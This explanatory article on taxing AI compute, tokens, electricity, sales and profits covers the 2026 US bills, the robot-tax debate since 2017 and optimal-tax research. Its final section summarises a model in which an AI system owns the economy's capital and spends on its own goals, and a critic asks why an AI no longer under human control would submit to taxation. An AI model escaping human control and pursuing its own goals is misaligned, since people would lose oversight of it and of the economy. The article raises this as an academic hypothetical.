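# Should AI compute be taxed to fund safety, public goods or redistribution?

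## What an AI tax would fall on

An AI tax could fall on the hardware that trains and runs AI models, the electricity that hardware uses, the use or sale of the models, or the profits and shares of the companies behind them. Members of the US Congress introduced bills to create several such taxes in 2026, none of which has become law. The sponsors would spend the money on anything from public jobs to cash dividends. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has also suggested an AI tax.

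### Compute, tokens and taxes on work

Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI models. It comes from specialised chips, which companies install by the thousand in data centres. Training is a long computation that sets the model's internal numbers, called weights. The developer then runs the trained model whenever someone asks it a question or gives it a task. Some developers own their data centres, while others rent compute from cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft.

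Language models read and write in tokens, which *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) defines as pieces of data, like words, that a model uses to process information and produce responses. AI companies charge business customers by the token and usually quote prices per million.

Governments are interested in taxing AI because they rely mainly on taxes on work. According to *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026), a catalogue of options from Vanderbilt University, about three-quarters of US federal tax revenue comes from labour, mainly through income and payroll taxes. On a $60,000 salary, employer and employee together owe about $9,200 in Social Security and Medicare contributions before any income tax. If the employer replaces that worker with an AI service, those contributions stop. The saving may become profit for the employer or the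 AI company, but US law taxes income from capital more lightly than income from work. Ramzanali adds that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI currently pay no federal corporate income tax because they make no profit.

### Normal returns, rents and inputs

Tax economists divide profit into a normal return and rent. The normal return is the profit, adjusted for risk, that is just enough to make an investment worthwhile, and rent is anything above it. Suppose a company can build a data centre for $100 million, and its investors could earn 8% a year on equally risky projects elsewhere. If the data centre earns $8 million a year, that is all normal return, and any tax on it sends the investors elsewhere. If it earns $20 million, $12 million is rent. A government can take half the rent and the owners will still build, because the $14 million they keep is more than the $8 million they could earn elsewhere.

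If the government instead charged every data centre of that size a fixed $6 million a year, it would collect the same sum from this one. But a second project that would have earned $10 million would not go ahead, because its owners would keep only $4 million.

Economic rent is harder to identify in a company's accounts than in a hypothetical example. AI developers spend heavily for years on projects that may fail, so a profit that looks enormous in a successful year may be no more than the return investors needed to take that risk.

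A separate idea, the production efficiency principle, holds that governments should not tax goods that businesses use to make other goods, and should pay for redistribution by taxing people's income or consumption. If a government taxes ovens, for example, some bakers will keep old ovens that burn more fuel, and the town will get less bread from the same flour, fuel and hours of work. A tax on bread can raise the same money and leaves each baker free to choose the cheapest way of baking. A tax on compute would fall alike on AI that businesses use to produce something else, as when a law firm drafts contracts with it, and AI that people consume directly, such as a chatbot they pay for at home.

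### Six tax bases

The tax base should depend on the tax's purpose. Gordon and Patel complain in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* that the debate has jumped to "which tax?" before settling what legislators want to achieve. The Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy (ITEP) lists three broad aims: a fairer distribution of income, a remedy for specific harms, and a public stake in the AI companies. An electricity tax might help remedy specific harms but do little to give the public a stake in the companies.

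The company that pays the tax does not always bear its cost. It may raise its prices, pay its suppliers less or accept a lower profit. The cost tends to fall on whichever customers, suppliers or owners have the fewest alternatives.

**Hardware.** Those who own, use or import chips would pay a compute tax. *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, by the economist Brian Albrecht, lists hours of chip time and processing power among the possible ways to measure it. Data-centre operators would try to pass the tax on to the developers who rent their machines, and developers would try to pass it on to their customers. Chip makers may bear part of it if falling orders force them to cut prices. The tax is due whether or not the hardware produces anything worth buying, so a failed training run is taxed as much as a successful one. Congress can also tax hardware indirectly by withdrawing a tax break.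 Senator Mark Warner's bill of July 2026 and a draft plan from Senator Ron Wyden would deny certain AI data centres full expensing, which, the Tax Foundation explains, lets a business deduct the whole cost of an investment immediately.

**Electricity.** Electricity use is easier to meter than computation. Senator Elizabeth Warren proposed an excise tax (a tax on a particular good or activity) on data centres' energy use in May 2026, as Roll Call reported in *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026). In August, Representative Andrea Salinas proposed charging data centres with more than 1 megawatt of capacity 1 cent per kilowatt-hour. She expects her bill to raise $1.76 billion a year, according to Leddy, in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*. Raising that much would require taxing 176 billion kilowatt-hours a year. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts around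 the clock would owe about $8.8 million a year. Operators would pay the tax but may pass it on to their customers, who can include banks and video-streaming services whose computing has nothing to do with AI. Wyden would tax the same operators on their gross receipts, meaning everything customers pay them before costs are deducted. He asked for comments on the plan by the end of August and promised a fuller draft in the autumn.

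A token tax falls on the use of AI models, and the AI company normally pays it to the government. If all its competitors owe the same tax, the company will probably pass most of it on to the businesses that buy AI by raising prices. The company has to bear more of the tax itself when customers can easily switch to an untaxed model or keep a human employee on the task.

**Sales.** A tax on AI revenue is also collected from the AI company, which will again try to pass it on. It differs from a token tax when the company gives AI away, bundles it with another product or uses it in-house, because the company then processes tokens without receiving a separate payment for them.

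**Profits.** Unlike a sales tax, a profits tax takes account of a company's costs. A company with $10 billion of sales and $9 billion of costs would owe $300 million under a 3% sales tax, or 30% of its profit. If its costs were $11 billion, it would make a loss and still owe $300 million, whereas a profits tax would collect nothing. Shareholders bear most of a profits tax to the extent that it falls only on rent, the profit above a normal return on investment. Where it cuts into the normal return, companies invest less, and workers and customers bear some of the cost.

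A levy on **company shares** takes ownership instead of cash. Existing shareholders bear it directly, because their holdings shrink. The main example is Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed one-time levy, which would give the government half of each large AI company.

### The House bill on tokens and sales

Representative Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, H.R. 10044, on 6 August 2026, with co-sponsors Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs. According to the official record (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), the bill's purpose is to tax "artificial intelligence token usage" and create a Work Protection Administration, a public jobs programme within the Department of Labor.

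The tax would apply to companies that develop, sell access to or modify certain foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that other products build on. Some research and nonprofit uses would be exempt. A bill summary, PolicyRisk's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, sets out the calculation. Each year the company works out two amounts and pays the larger:

- a token amount, which starts at 2% of the fair market value of the tokens it processes;
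- a transaction amount, which starts at 3% of what it receives for AI services, plus certain dealings with related companies.

Those starting rates apply while U-4 unemployment is at or below 5%. U-4 is an official measure that also counts people who have given up looking for work because they believe there is none for them, so it runs slightly above the headline rate. Above 5%, formulas in the bill raise both percentages. In *Tax AI to Create Jobs*, Casar (2026) had cited the Universal Service Fund as a precedent. It is a charge on telephone companies that the government adjusts every quarter to cover the cost of subsidised phone lines.

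Casar presents the rising tax rate as a response to job losses from AI, but U-4 does not separate those losses from any others. An ordinary recession that pushed U-4 past 5% would raise the tax on AI companies just as their customers were cutting back.

A firm with $10 billion of AI sales that processes tokens worth $10 billion has a token amount of $200 million and a transaction amount of $300 million, so it owes $300 million. If it also ran a popular free chatbot and its own engineers used the model all day, raising the value of its tokens to $20 billion with no change in sales, its token amount would be $400 million and it would owe that instead. The token amount is larger only when a firm's tokens are worth more than one and a half times its AI sales.

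Whether free and internal use counts therefore matters a good deal, and accounts of the bill differ on this. PolicyRisk describes the base as tokens "processed", which would seem to include such use. The sponsors' press release, Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), describes it as the tokens companies "sell". On that narrower reading, the token amount would seldom apply, because 2% of the tokens' market value would exceed 3% of revenue only if a company sold them for less than two-thirds of that value. This might happen with heavy users on a flat monthly subscription.

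Casar has given a different reason for calculating the tax two ways. He told the New York Times, in an interview reprinted in TaxProf Blog's *The AI Token Tax*, that a company could lower its tax by redefining what it calls a token, and that the revenue measure guards against this. In May he had wanted the second measure to be the computing power used to train and run models. Revenue is far easier to audit, but a measure of computing power would have covered training directly.

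Open-weight models need a separate rule because anyone can download and run them, often without anyone selling tokens. Under Casar's bill, a company that deploys such a model pays the tax if it uses the model to reduce workforce costs. An insurer that used one to replace half its claims staff would owe tax, but presumably not if it kept its staff and used the model to handle twice as many claims. Many cases will be less clear, such as firms that don't replace people who leave. Tax officials would also have to put a market value on tokens that no one bought.

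The interviewer raised the economists' objection that tokens are a business input and that a tax on corporate profits would do less damage. Casar answered that revenue from an AI tax grows with AI use, and so with the need for jobs, whereas corporate profits "could be related or unrelated to the A.I. itself." He has also argued that a tax on AI works even if employers dismiss people before the AI companies make any profit. Given the losses at the leading developers, that is an advantage over a profits tax. The drawback is that the tax applies whether a company is earning rent, earning a normal return or making a loss.

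Casar wants the tax to fall "on AI providers, not consumers". Congress can decide which group files the return, but it has much less control over how much providers raise their prices in response.

### Senator Kelly's three taxes

Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona introduced the Make AI Work for Americans Act on 24 September 2026. According to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly's labor-focused 'AI Horizon Fund'* (2026), it would create three taxes on the largest technology companies, covering digital advertising revenue, AI usage and the "excess profits" of AI firms. The proceeds would go into a fund for worker programmes and higher unemployment benefits. The fund would start with $30 billion from the Treasury and repay it over time.

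The advertising tax applies regardless of AI use. It falls on companies such as Google and Meta, which earn most of their money from advertising, and advertisers may pay more as a result. The tax on excess profits comes closest to a tax on rent, provided the law sets the threshold for "excess" above the normal return. It would raise little from developers that are still losing money.

The tax columnist Andrew Leahey (2026) criticized the usage tax in Kelly's bill for pricing "computational processing" but defining one unit of it as 10 kilobytes of binary data. File size is a poor measure of the computation used to produce a file. Ten kilobytes holds roughly 1,700 words of plain English text, while a 2-megabyte picture would count as 200 units. A model may compute for an hour on a hard problem and return an answer that fits inside one unit. The tax would therefore fall heavily on images and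 video, and only lightly on the legal drafting or programming that worries the bill's supporters. Compressing a picture would also reduce the tax on it.

Tokens track computation better than kilobytes do, but they are not a fixed unit either. Companies divide text into tokens differently, and a large model uses far more computing per token than a small one. Speaking to Bloomberg Government, Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the American Action Forum, a policy institute, asked how anyone would identify a single token for tax purposes.

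### A share of the price or a flat charge

A tax set as a percentage of price avoids most of the trouble over units, because it depends only on the amount of money paid. Amodei suggested a tax of this kind in 2025. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) recounts that the government would take 3% of the revenue from model usage, to be "redistributed in some way", and that he called this a reasonable solution even though it ran against his own economic interest. Anthropic has since published wider economic proposals.

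In *Start collecting an AI "token tax" now*, Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, gives a higher rate as an example, a 10% surcharge on token charges, and says his company would be willing to pay it. He writes that this would roughly match the rate employers pay in payroll taxes and would reduce the incentive to replace workers with AI. But the same rate would raise less money if the AI service is cheaper than the worker it replaces. If an AI service does a $60,000 job for $5,000, the surcharge comes to $500, while 10% of the salary would have been $6,000.

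Other advocates would tax AI by the token. During her campaign for the US Senate, Michigan state senator Mallory McMorrow proposed a charge on commercial AI use, which the newsletter The AI Daily Brief described as "a fraction of a cent per token." The newsletter also lists the investor Mark Cuban among those calling for an AI tax. The size of the tax depends heavily on the fraction. A tenth of a cent per token is $1,000 per million tokens, a hundred times the price of a model that sells at $10 per million. A much smaller charge of 50 cents per million tokens is 0.00005 cents per token.

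Even at 50 cents, a flat charge treats models very unequally:

| Tax | On a model priced at $10 per million tokens | On a model priced at $1 per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's 3% of revenue | 30 cents | 3 cents |
| Weinberg's 10% surcharge | $1 | 10 cents |
| Flat 50 cents per million tokens | 50 cents (5% of the price) | 50 cents (50% of the price) |

Compared with Weinberg's surcharge, the flat charge is half as large on the expensive model and five times as large on the cheap one. It would weigh most on buyers of cheap models, who tend to have small budgets or large volumes of simple work. If token prices fell, the charge would make up a larger share of the price unless Congress kept lowering it.

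With a flat charge per token, nobody has to estimate a market value for tokens that a company gives away or uses internally, because a count is enough. But a company can change the count, and one that made its tokens twice as long would halve its tax on the same text.

### The bills after the November 2026 elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, and the Tax Foundation, in *Should We Tax Artificial Intelligence?*, expects several new federal tax issues to come up in 2027 as a result. Any bill that the current Congress has not passed when it ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, so Casar, Kelly and Salinas would each have to reintroduce theirs. The House has held no recorded vote on Casar's bill. Ro Khanna joined its three original sponsors on 20 August, while Kelly's bill had no co-sponsors when he introduced it. The Constitution requires tax bills to begin in the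 House, which favours Casar's House bill over Kelly's Senate bill.

In September, before Democrats won their new majority, Roll Call found that they had yet to unite behind any one approach to AI's economic effects. President Trump can veto whatever they pass, and overriding a veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, including some Republicans. Republican senators disagree about taxing AI. Mike Rounds of South Dakota told Roll Call in June that a tax would slow AI down and send it elsewhere, while Josh Hawley of Missouri called the push to tax AI companies "not bad".

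## Robot taxes and the claim that tax law favours machines

The case for taxing AI repeats one that economists and politicians have debated about robots since 2017. The argument is that governments tax wages more heavily than machines, so employers automate some jobs that people could do for the same cost before tax, and revenue falls as the wages disappear. A tax on robots or on the employers who install them would close the gap between the two tax rates.

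US tax law favours machines because nobody owes payroll tax or personal income tax on a robot's work. Advocates of robot taxes often point instead to the employer's immediate deduction for the whole cost of a robot, but employers can deduct wages immediately too. The robot's owner does owe tax on the profit it earns, but the immediate deduction largely cancels that tax on a normal return. At a corporate tax rate of 21%, the government in effect pays 21% of the robot's cost and later takes 21% of its earnings.

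Suppose a worker costs an employer $60,000 a year, of which $15,000 goes to taxes and $45,000 reaches the worker. A machine that does the same job costs $55,000 a year, including $1,000 of tax. The employer saves $5,000 by switching, but the machine uses $54,000 of resources to do work that someone would have done for $45,000. If the worker stays unemployed, the government also loses about $14,000 a year, minus any tax it collects on the employer's saving.

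But if the worker soon finds another job at the same pay, the government gets its $15,000 back, and the economy gains $60,000 worth of extra work for $54,000 of resources. So the argument for a robot tax holds only if displaced workers stay out of work or take lower-paid jobs.

### Gates and Summers

Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates made the robot tax famous in an interview with Delaney, *Bill Gates* (2017). If a factory worker does $50,000 worth of work, Gates said, the government collects income tax and social security tax on it, and "you'd think that we'd tax the robot at a similar level." He said the money could pay people to care for the elderly, teach smaller classes and help children with special needs. Gates was also willing to slow automation, because he expected machines to take over warehouse work, driving and cleaning at about the same time.

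Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, replied within weeks in *Robots are wealth creators and taxing them is illogical* (Summers 2017). He first asked why anyone would single out robots, when airport kiosks that print boarding passes, word processors and mobile banking also save labour, and vaccines destroy jobs in medicine by preventing disease. He doubted that experts could separate labour-saving technology from technology that makes workers more productive, or that the tax authorities could apply the distinction if they did. Nobody has answered this objection well. The same warehouse robot may replace one employee and make another twice as productive.

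Summers also argued that innovators keep only a small part of the benefit they create, because competitors copy them and prices fall. Much automation improves the product too, as when a robot helps a surgeon operate more precisely. On this view, there is as much reason to subsidise such machines as to tax them. The argument is stronger for inventing new machines than for a supermarket buying its five-hundredth self-checkout till, which creates little new knowledge.

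Summers's most fundamental objection was that a robot tax shrinks the economy when the government could let it grow and share out the gains. He gave the example of 50 people who can make robots that do the work of 100, and argued that a high enough tax would stop anyone from making them. But the tax would have to reach 100% of the robots' cost, because they cost the wages of 50 people and save the wages of 100. Gates's proposal, to tax the robots about as much as the workers they replace, might add the equivalent of 25 wages, which would not stop them. It would stop robots that take 90 people to make and do the work of 100, but the economy would then lose the work of 10 people rather than 50. The economist Dean Baker objected on similar grounds, calling the proposal a tax on productivity growth (Baker 2017).

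Summers preferred retraining, wage subsidies for the groups hit hardest, infrastructure spending and possibly public jobs. He added that a tax on technology would tend to push production abroad. He argued for growing the economy first, but this relies on governments compensating the losers afterwards, which they may be unable or unwilling to do.

In August 2026, Gates extended his proposal from robots to AI tokens in an essay, *The choices we make about AI now are critical* (Gates, 2026). Pringle (2026), in *Bill Gates wants to tax robots to deter businesses from replacing humans*, quotes him as writing that the tax "would slow the rush away from human labor a little" and pay for retraining and a stronger safety net. Gates now also responds to the charge of inefficiency, writing that critics overlook the value of work to individuals and society, and that with so much innovation coming, "we'll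 be able to afford a little inefficiency" to keep people employed.

That reply accepts much of Summers's economics but disputes his priorities, and it does not address the problem of definition. Gates wants a targeted tax that spares beneficial uses such as cheaper medicine and education, but an AI tutor can both make education cheaper and replace a teacher. Counting tokens is easier than deciding what a robot is, but the count does not show whether anyone lost a job. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, says he favours taxes but does not agree with Gates's plan, according to Pringle's *‘I’m in favor of taxes,’ says Nvidia’s Jensen Huang* (2026).

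### Robot taxes in law and politics

Mady Delvaux, a member of the European Parliament from Luxembourg, made the proposal that came closest to a legislature's approval, in a draft report on robotics law published in May 2016. She proposed considering a requirement that companies report how much robots and AI contributed to their results, so that governments could use the figures for tax and social security contributions. Companies would have disclosed how many "smart robots" they used and how much they saved in contributions by using them in place of people. She also urged member states to consider a general basic income.

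In February 2017, the month of Gates's interview, the Parliament passed a resolution on robotics without the tax proposal. The vote was 396 to 123, with 85 abstentions, according to TNW's *How Bill Gates uses AI*. The resolution still asked the European Commission to examine whether social security systems would remain viable as robots spread. Delvaux complained that a coalition of parties had refused a forward-looking debate about workers. Even her original text would not have imposed a tax, because the Parliament can only ask the Commission to propose a law, and EU tax laws normally need every member state to agree.

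South Korea's government proposed cutting a tax credit for automation equipment, a plan that newspapers reported in August 2017 as the world's first robot tax. The credit let companies subtract between 3% and 7% of their spending on this equipment from their tax bills, depending on their size, and the plan would lower that rate by up to two percentage points. A large company that bought a $1 million robot would get $10,000 off its tax instead of $30,000. South Korea would still subsidise the robot, but commentators called the change a robot tax because it made automation slightly more expensive, as a tax would.

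American proposals have mostly targeted employers. *Bill Gates’ Plan to Tax Robots Could Become a Reality* (Price, 2017) reported that San Francisco city supervisor Jane Kim was pushing for a robot tax. Bill de Blasio, then mayor of New York and a candidate for president, proposed a national version in September 2019. A new federal agency would have reviewed companies' plans to automate. A large company that eliminated jobs without offering adequate replacements would have paid five years of payroll taxes up front for each job eliminated. On a $60,000 salary, that comes to about $23,000 counting only the employer's share, or $46,000 counting the employee's share as well. The revenue would have funded infrastructure, health care and green energy jobs.

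De Blasio's tax would not require officials to decide which machines are robots, but they would have to decide why a job disappeared. A company could blame its job cuts on weak sales. A new company that never employed people for the work would owe nothing, which would help it undercut an older rival that had replaced its workers with machines. De Blasio left the race later that month.

Senator Bernie Sanders revived the idea of a robot tax in October 2025. His staff on the Senate's labour committee warned in a report that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs within ten years, an estimate they produced with the help of ChatGPT. They recommended taxing large corporations that replace workers with machines and using the revenue to help those workers, but left the details of the tax to later legislation. Sanders's 2026 proposal to take shares in AI companies would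 not require the government to determine which jobs a machine has replaced.

### How large is the tax gap?

The main evidence that tax law favours machines comes from *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020), which estimates effective tax rates. These rates measure how much all the relevant taxes, after deductions, reduce the return from hiring a worker or buying a machine.

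For labour, they combined the 15.3% payroll tax with an average income tax of about 10% for people below the top 5% of earners. They then adjusted for benefits such as health insurance, which are untaxed but worth only about 65 cents to workers per dollar spent. This gave a tax rate of 25.5%, or 33.5% if the welfare payments that people lose when they take a job are included.

To estimate the effective tax rate on machines and software, they started from the taxes corporations actually paid rather than the official rate. They added shareholders' taxes on dividends and capital gains, and adjusted for businesses that pay no corporate tax and for companies deducting interest on loans. They then calculated how much companies gain by deducting the cost of equipment early. The effective rate was about 20% in 2000, 10% in the 2010s and 5% after the tax cuts of 2017. More generous rules for deducting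 the cost of equipment, known as depreciation, explain about half of the fall between 2000 and the 2010s.

Acemoglu and colleagues then put these rates into a model in which firms give each task to a worker or a machine, whichever costs less. They compared the tax system of the 2010s with several alternatives:

| Policy | Tax on labour | Tax on equipment and software | Extra automation tax | Change in employment |
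|---|---|---|---|---|
| US system in the 2010s | 25.5% | 10% | None | – |
| Optimal taxes on labour and capital | 18.2% | 26.7% | None | +4.0% |
| Automation tax alone | 25.5% | 10% | 10.2% | +1.1% |
| Automation tax and slightly lower labour tax | 24.9% | 10% | 13.1% | +2.0% |

The best policy in the table has no automation tax, because firms make efficient choices about automation once the government has set the right tax rates on labour and capital. The automation tax is a second-best measure for a government that cannot change those rates. With a tax of 10.2%, firms would automate a task only if doing so cut its cost by more than 10.2%. Output would fall by just 0.1%, because the automation that firms abandoned would have saved them little. Acemoglu and colleagues call this "so-so automation".

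Their automation tax also differs from an ordinary robot tax because it falls only on machines in tasks where people still have a comparative advantage. They would often subsidise machines in tasks much better suited to machines. A tax on all compute would not distinguish between these tasks. Restrepo has criticised the idea partly for that reason, saying it would also raise costs for drug discovery and weather forecasting, according to PYMNTS's *A New Idea Is Gaining Ground* (2026).

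Other economists have questioned the size of these effects and whether the tax is practical. The optimal rates depend on how much people cut saving and investment when the government taxes the return. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that a 1% fall in the after-tax return reduces the supply of capital by 0.65%. *Comments on “Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?”* (Zwick 2020) cites estimates of 6% to 14% from an earlier study of depreciation rules. When Acemoglu's paper was presented, the economist Robert Hall suggested that if the response is unlimited, the best tax on capital is around 10%, roughly what the United States charged in the 2010s. Acemoglu replied that evidence on savers points to a response of about 0.7%. He and his colleagues also found that the gains in employment and welfare fell by about half when they assumed that capital markets were as imperfect as labour markets.

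Direct evidence on depreciation and jobs only partly supports the argument. Zwick points to studies in which employment held steady or rose in places where companies benefited most from faster deductions. One study found that companies hired more skilled workers and fewer unskilled ones. Machines may have replaced some workers while business growth created jobs for others.

The labour economist Lawrence Katz doubted that tax officials could tell which investments displace workers in marginal tasks, in a comment printed with Acemoglu and colleagues' paper. Driverless lorries, for example, might look like so-so automation today but later create new markets for fresh food. Katz also cited French evidence that automation raised employment in industries facing foreign competition. Zwick expected companies to relabel their equipment to escape the tax, as they already do to claim faster depreciation.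 Acemoglu agreed that the practical side needed more thought.

### Depreciation since 2017

The 2017 tax law let companies deduct the full cost of most equipment immediately from 2018 to 2022. The share they could deduct immediately then fell to 80% in 2023, 60% in 2024 and 40% at the start of 2025, which narrowed the tax gap between labour and machines. In July 2025 Congress permanently restored the full deduction for equipment acquired after 19 January that year. The 5% rate that Acemoglu and colleagues calculated for full deduction is therefore a better guide to the present than their 10% for the 2010s, although it is not a measurement for 2026.

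Data centres and their chips benefit from the same rule. Ramzanali lists it among the tax preferences that help fund the AI boom. He reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025, a total that includes more than depreciation.

Zwick thinks the effect of depreciation on automation is easy to overstate, because a faster deduction changes when a company saves tax, not how much it saves. A company taxed at 21% saves $210,000 on a $1 million machine either way. Spreading the deduction over five equal annual instalments, starting now, would cost it about $8,000 at an interest rate of 2% and $19,000 at 5%, both less than 2% of the machine's price. However, Zwick was writing after a decade of very low interest rates, and a faster deduction is worth more when rates are higher. Payroll tax has a much larger effect on the choice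 between a worker and a machine.

### Fixing the gap without a robot tax

In *Should Robots Pay Taxes?* (2018), Ryan Abbott and Bret Bogenschneider argued that tax law should be neutral between people and machines. They suggested that governments could deny companies some deductions for machines that replace workers, or give them extra deductions for employing people. Governments could also model an automation tax on US unemployment insurance, which charges employers more if they have laid off more staff. They could introduce a "corporate self-employment tax" to replace the payroll taxes lost when a company earns its profits with few employees, or raise the corporate tax rate. Abbott and Bogenschneider thought some combination might work best.

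Only some of these remedies require officials to identify a robot. Ramzanali likewise lists equal treatment of labour and capital as a separate option from a robot tax. According to PYMNTS, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson accepts that companies pay less tax when they replace workers with machines, but suggests that fixing the imbalance could do more good than a new tax on computing. Cutting payroll taxes would make people cheaper to hire without making machines more expensive. Bruegel (2017) had already described this alternative in its round-up of replies to Gates.

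Calculations by Acemoglu and colleagues support that reply. In their model, the cuts in capital taxes between 2000 and the mid-2010s raised employment by 1%, at a cost of about $163,000 per job. An equally expensive cut in labour taxes would have raised employment by 3.6%, at $46,000 per job. Such a cut would be difficult politically as well as economically, because payroll taxes pay for Social Security and Medicare. Congress would need to replace the money, and the most obvious way is to raise taxes on capital, which it has repeatedly cut.

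### When economists would tax robots anyway

Even if taxes were neutral between machines and workers, a government might want a robot tax to reduce inequality. This contradicts the production efficiency principle, under which the government leaves machines untaxed and redistributes through taxes on people. Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees proved the principle in 1971 on the assumption that the government could tax each kind of labour at its own rate. In practice, tax officials see what someone earns but not whether a robot could do that person's job, so they cannot lower taxes for assembly-line workers without also lowering them for everyone else on the same income.

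A robot tax avoids this limit by changing wages. If robots cost more, factories buy fewer of them and demand more routine labour, so routine workers earn more. The engineers whose work the robots complement earn somewhat less. The wage gap narrows without the government having to identify either group, but factories produce less than they could.

Three studies have calculated how high such a tax should be. *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Joao Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles, 2017, revised in 2022) models workers who choose an occupation when young and cannot change it later. In this model, the best robot tax is about 5% in the first decade and falls to zero as the existing routine workers retire. It falls because younger people can still train for other work, and keeping routine wages high for longer would draw more of them into jobs that machines are about to take.

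Uwe Thuemmel's *Optimal Taxation of Robots* (2018) divides workers into three groups: low-paid manual service workers, middle-paid routine workers and high-paid professionals. Taxing robots raises routine workers' wages, which narrows their gap with professionals but widens their gap with manual service workers. The best policy could therefore be a tax or a subsidy, depending on which effect matters more. For the United States, Thuemmel found that the best tax was small, brought little benefit and became negligible as robots got cheaper.

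In *Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (2018), Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning derived a formula for calculating the best robot tax from the measured effects of robots on wages, without a detailed model of the economy. With estimates for American workers, the formula gave a tax of between 1% and 3.7% of a robot's value. They also showed that the best tax can fall as automation advances, even while inequality grows.

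These rates are low because a robot tax is an indirect way to help routine workers. Every robot purchase that the tax prevents reduces output, and only part of the benefit reaches those workers. Income taxes and benefits already do much of the redistribution. As robots take over more routine work, the tax can support the wages of fewer workers.

The three studies were about machines that replace routine workers on low or middle incomes. AI can also do the work of programmers and lawyers, who earn far more than average. A tax that protected their wages would widen the gap between them and everyone else, so the studies' reasoning could justify subsidising that kind of AI.

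## Whether taxing compute is efficient, slows AI or moves it abroad

Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, two public-finance economists, advise governments not to tax compute yet, but to prepare in case they have to later. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2026), they consider how a government should raise money if AI takes over most work. As long as people consume most output, the economists would tax rents and what people buy, including AI services, but not the compute that businesses use in production. If AI systems eventually consume most output themselves, the economists would have governments tax those systems' capital directly. Korinek holds an unpaid seat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, but the company had no input into the analysis, according to a disclosure in *The future of tax policy* (2026), their plain-language version of the paper.

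### While people do the consuming

Korinek and Lockwood calculate the most that a government could collect from taxes on work. A higher rate brings in more from each hour worked, but people work fewer hours, so beyond some point revenue falls. As a share of the economy's output, the maximum is

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

where α is the share of income that goes to capital and ε is how strongly labour supply responds to pay. An ε of 0.5 means that a 10% cut in take-home pay reduces work by about 5%. If capital receives a third of all income, roughly its share today, the maximum is 50% of output. If capital receives 90%, the maximum is about 9.5%, and collecting even that would take a tax rate of 95%.

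The formula gives a share of output, not a sum of money. If AI made the economy six times as large, 9.5% of output would be worth more than 50% of today's output. But the cost of supporting people without wages would probably grow with the economy too.

A consumption tax would still raise money, because it applies to spending whether the money comes from wages, dividends or inherited wealth. Under a 25% sales tax, $100 buys $80 worth of goods. A 20% tax on wages combined with a one-off 20% tax on existing wealth would have the same effect.

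Korinek and Lockwood prefer a consumption tax to a tax on the normal return on capital, because taxing the return penalises people who save to spend later. At 5% interest, $1,000 grows to about $4,300 in 30 years. If the government takes a fifth of the interest every year, the $1,000 grows to only about $3,200. The saver loses a quarter of what she could have spent, while someone who spends the $1,000 at once loses nothing. A consumption tax takes the same share from both, so it doesn't discourage saving.

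Korinek and Lockwood estimate that the United States would need a high consumption tax, about 37.5%, to replace all its present taxes. If evasion kept the rate below what the government needed, they would accept some tax on the normal return as a second-best way to redistribute. They would tax rents heavily in any case, including those from land, radio spectrum, monopoly and datasets that nobody can replicate.

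In this scheme, a token tax is sensible if it falls on consumers and exempts businesses, but a compute tax is not, because compute is equipment for making other things. Korinek and Lockwood liken taxing it to "taxing steel during the industrial revolution". Albrecht points out that a token tax with a business exemption is just a sales tax or value-added tax (VAT) on AI services. Most rich countries already charge VAT, which businesses can reclaim on what they buy.

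The exemption for business customers would disappoint many supporters of AI taxes. A company that replaces its call centre with an AI service would owe nothing because it is a business customer, while someone who pays for a chatbot at home would owe the tax. Casar's bill doesn't distinguish between business and home customers, so it fails Korinek and Lockwood's test.

### When AI systems keep the output

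Korinek and Lockwood then imagine an AI system that owns all the economy's capital. It reinvests most of what it produces and spends the rest on its own goals. That spending benefits no human, and the government cannot tax it. People live entirely on the tax revenue. The government is like someone harvesting a growing forest, because whatever it takes this year cannot grow for next year.

The best tax rate in this model is 1 − β, where β is the weight people give to next year's well-being relative to this year's. If they discount the future by 4% a year, β is 0.96 and the tax is 4% a year.

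The 4% tax is heavier than it sounds because it falls on the capital stock, not on profits. Suppose the system starts the year with $100 billion and ends it with $120 billion, after spending on its own goals. The tax takes $4.8 billion, nearly a quarter of the year's gain, while a 4% tax on profits would take $0.8 billion.

In a variant of the model, people are less willing to delay consumption in return for growth. Because they expect to be much richer later, they want to consume more now, and the best rate rises to about 11%. Using the same figures, the government would take about $13 billion of the $20 billion gain.

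Both rates depend on the strong assumptions that output rises in proportion to capital, that the tax rate never changes, and that the system spends the same share of its resources on its own goals however heavily the government taxes it. They also assume that the government can still make the system pay.

Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, written about an earlier draft, doubted that last assumption. He asked why an AI that humans no longer controlled would let them tax it. If humans were still in charge, he thought taxing capital would be less radical than the draft implied, since most countries already tax dividends, capital gains and corporate profits. He also argued that these taxes help people accept the economic system as legitimate, a benefit that standard models ignore, and that losing some investment would matter little in a world of abundance.

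Weinzierl was more worried about people losing their careers. The model can redistribute only by paying everyone the same amount, and he suspected that such a universal income would do little to help societies adjust. He suggested subsidising work instead, including meaningful work that is currently unpaid. The final paper accepts that today's tax systems are better prepared than they look, partly because governments could build a tax on AI systems from existing corporate taxes.

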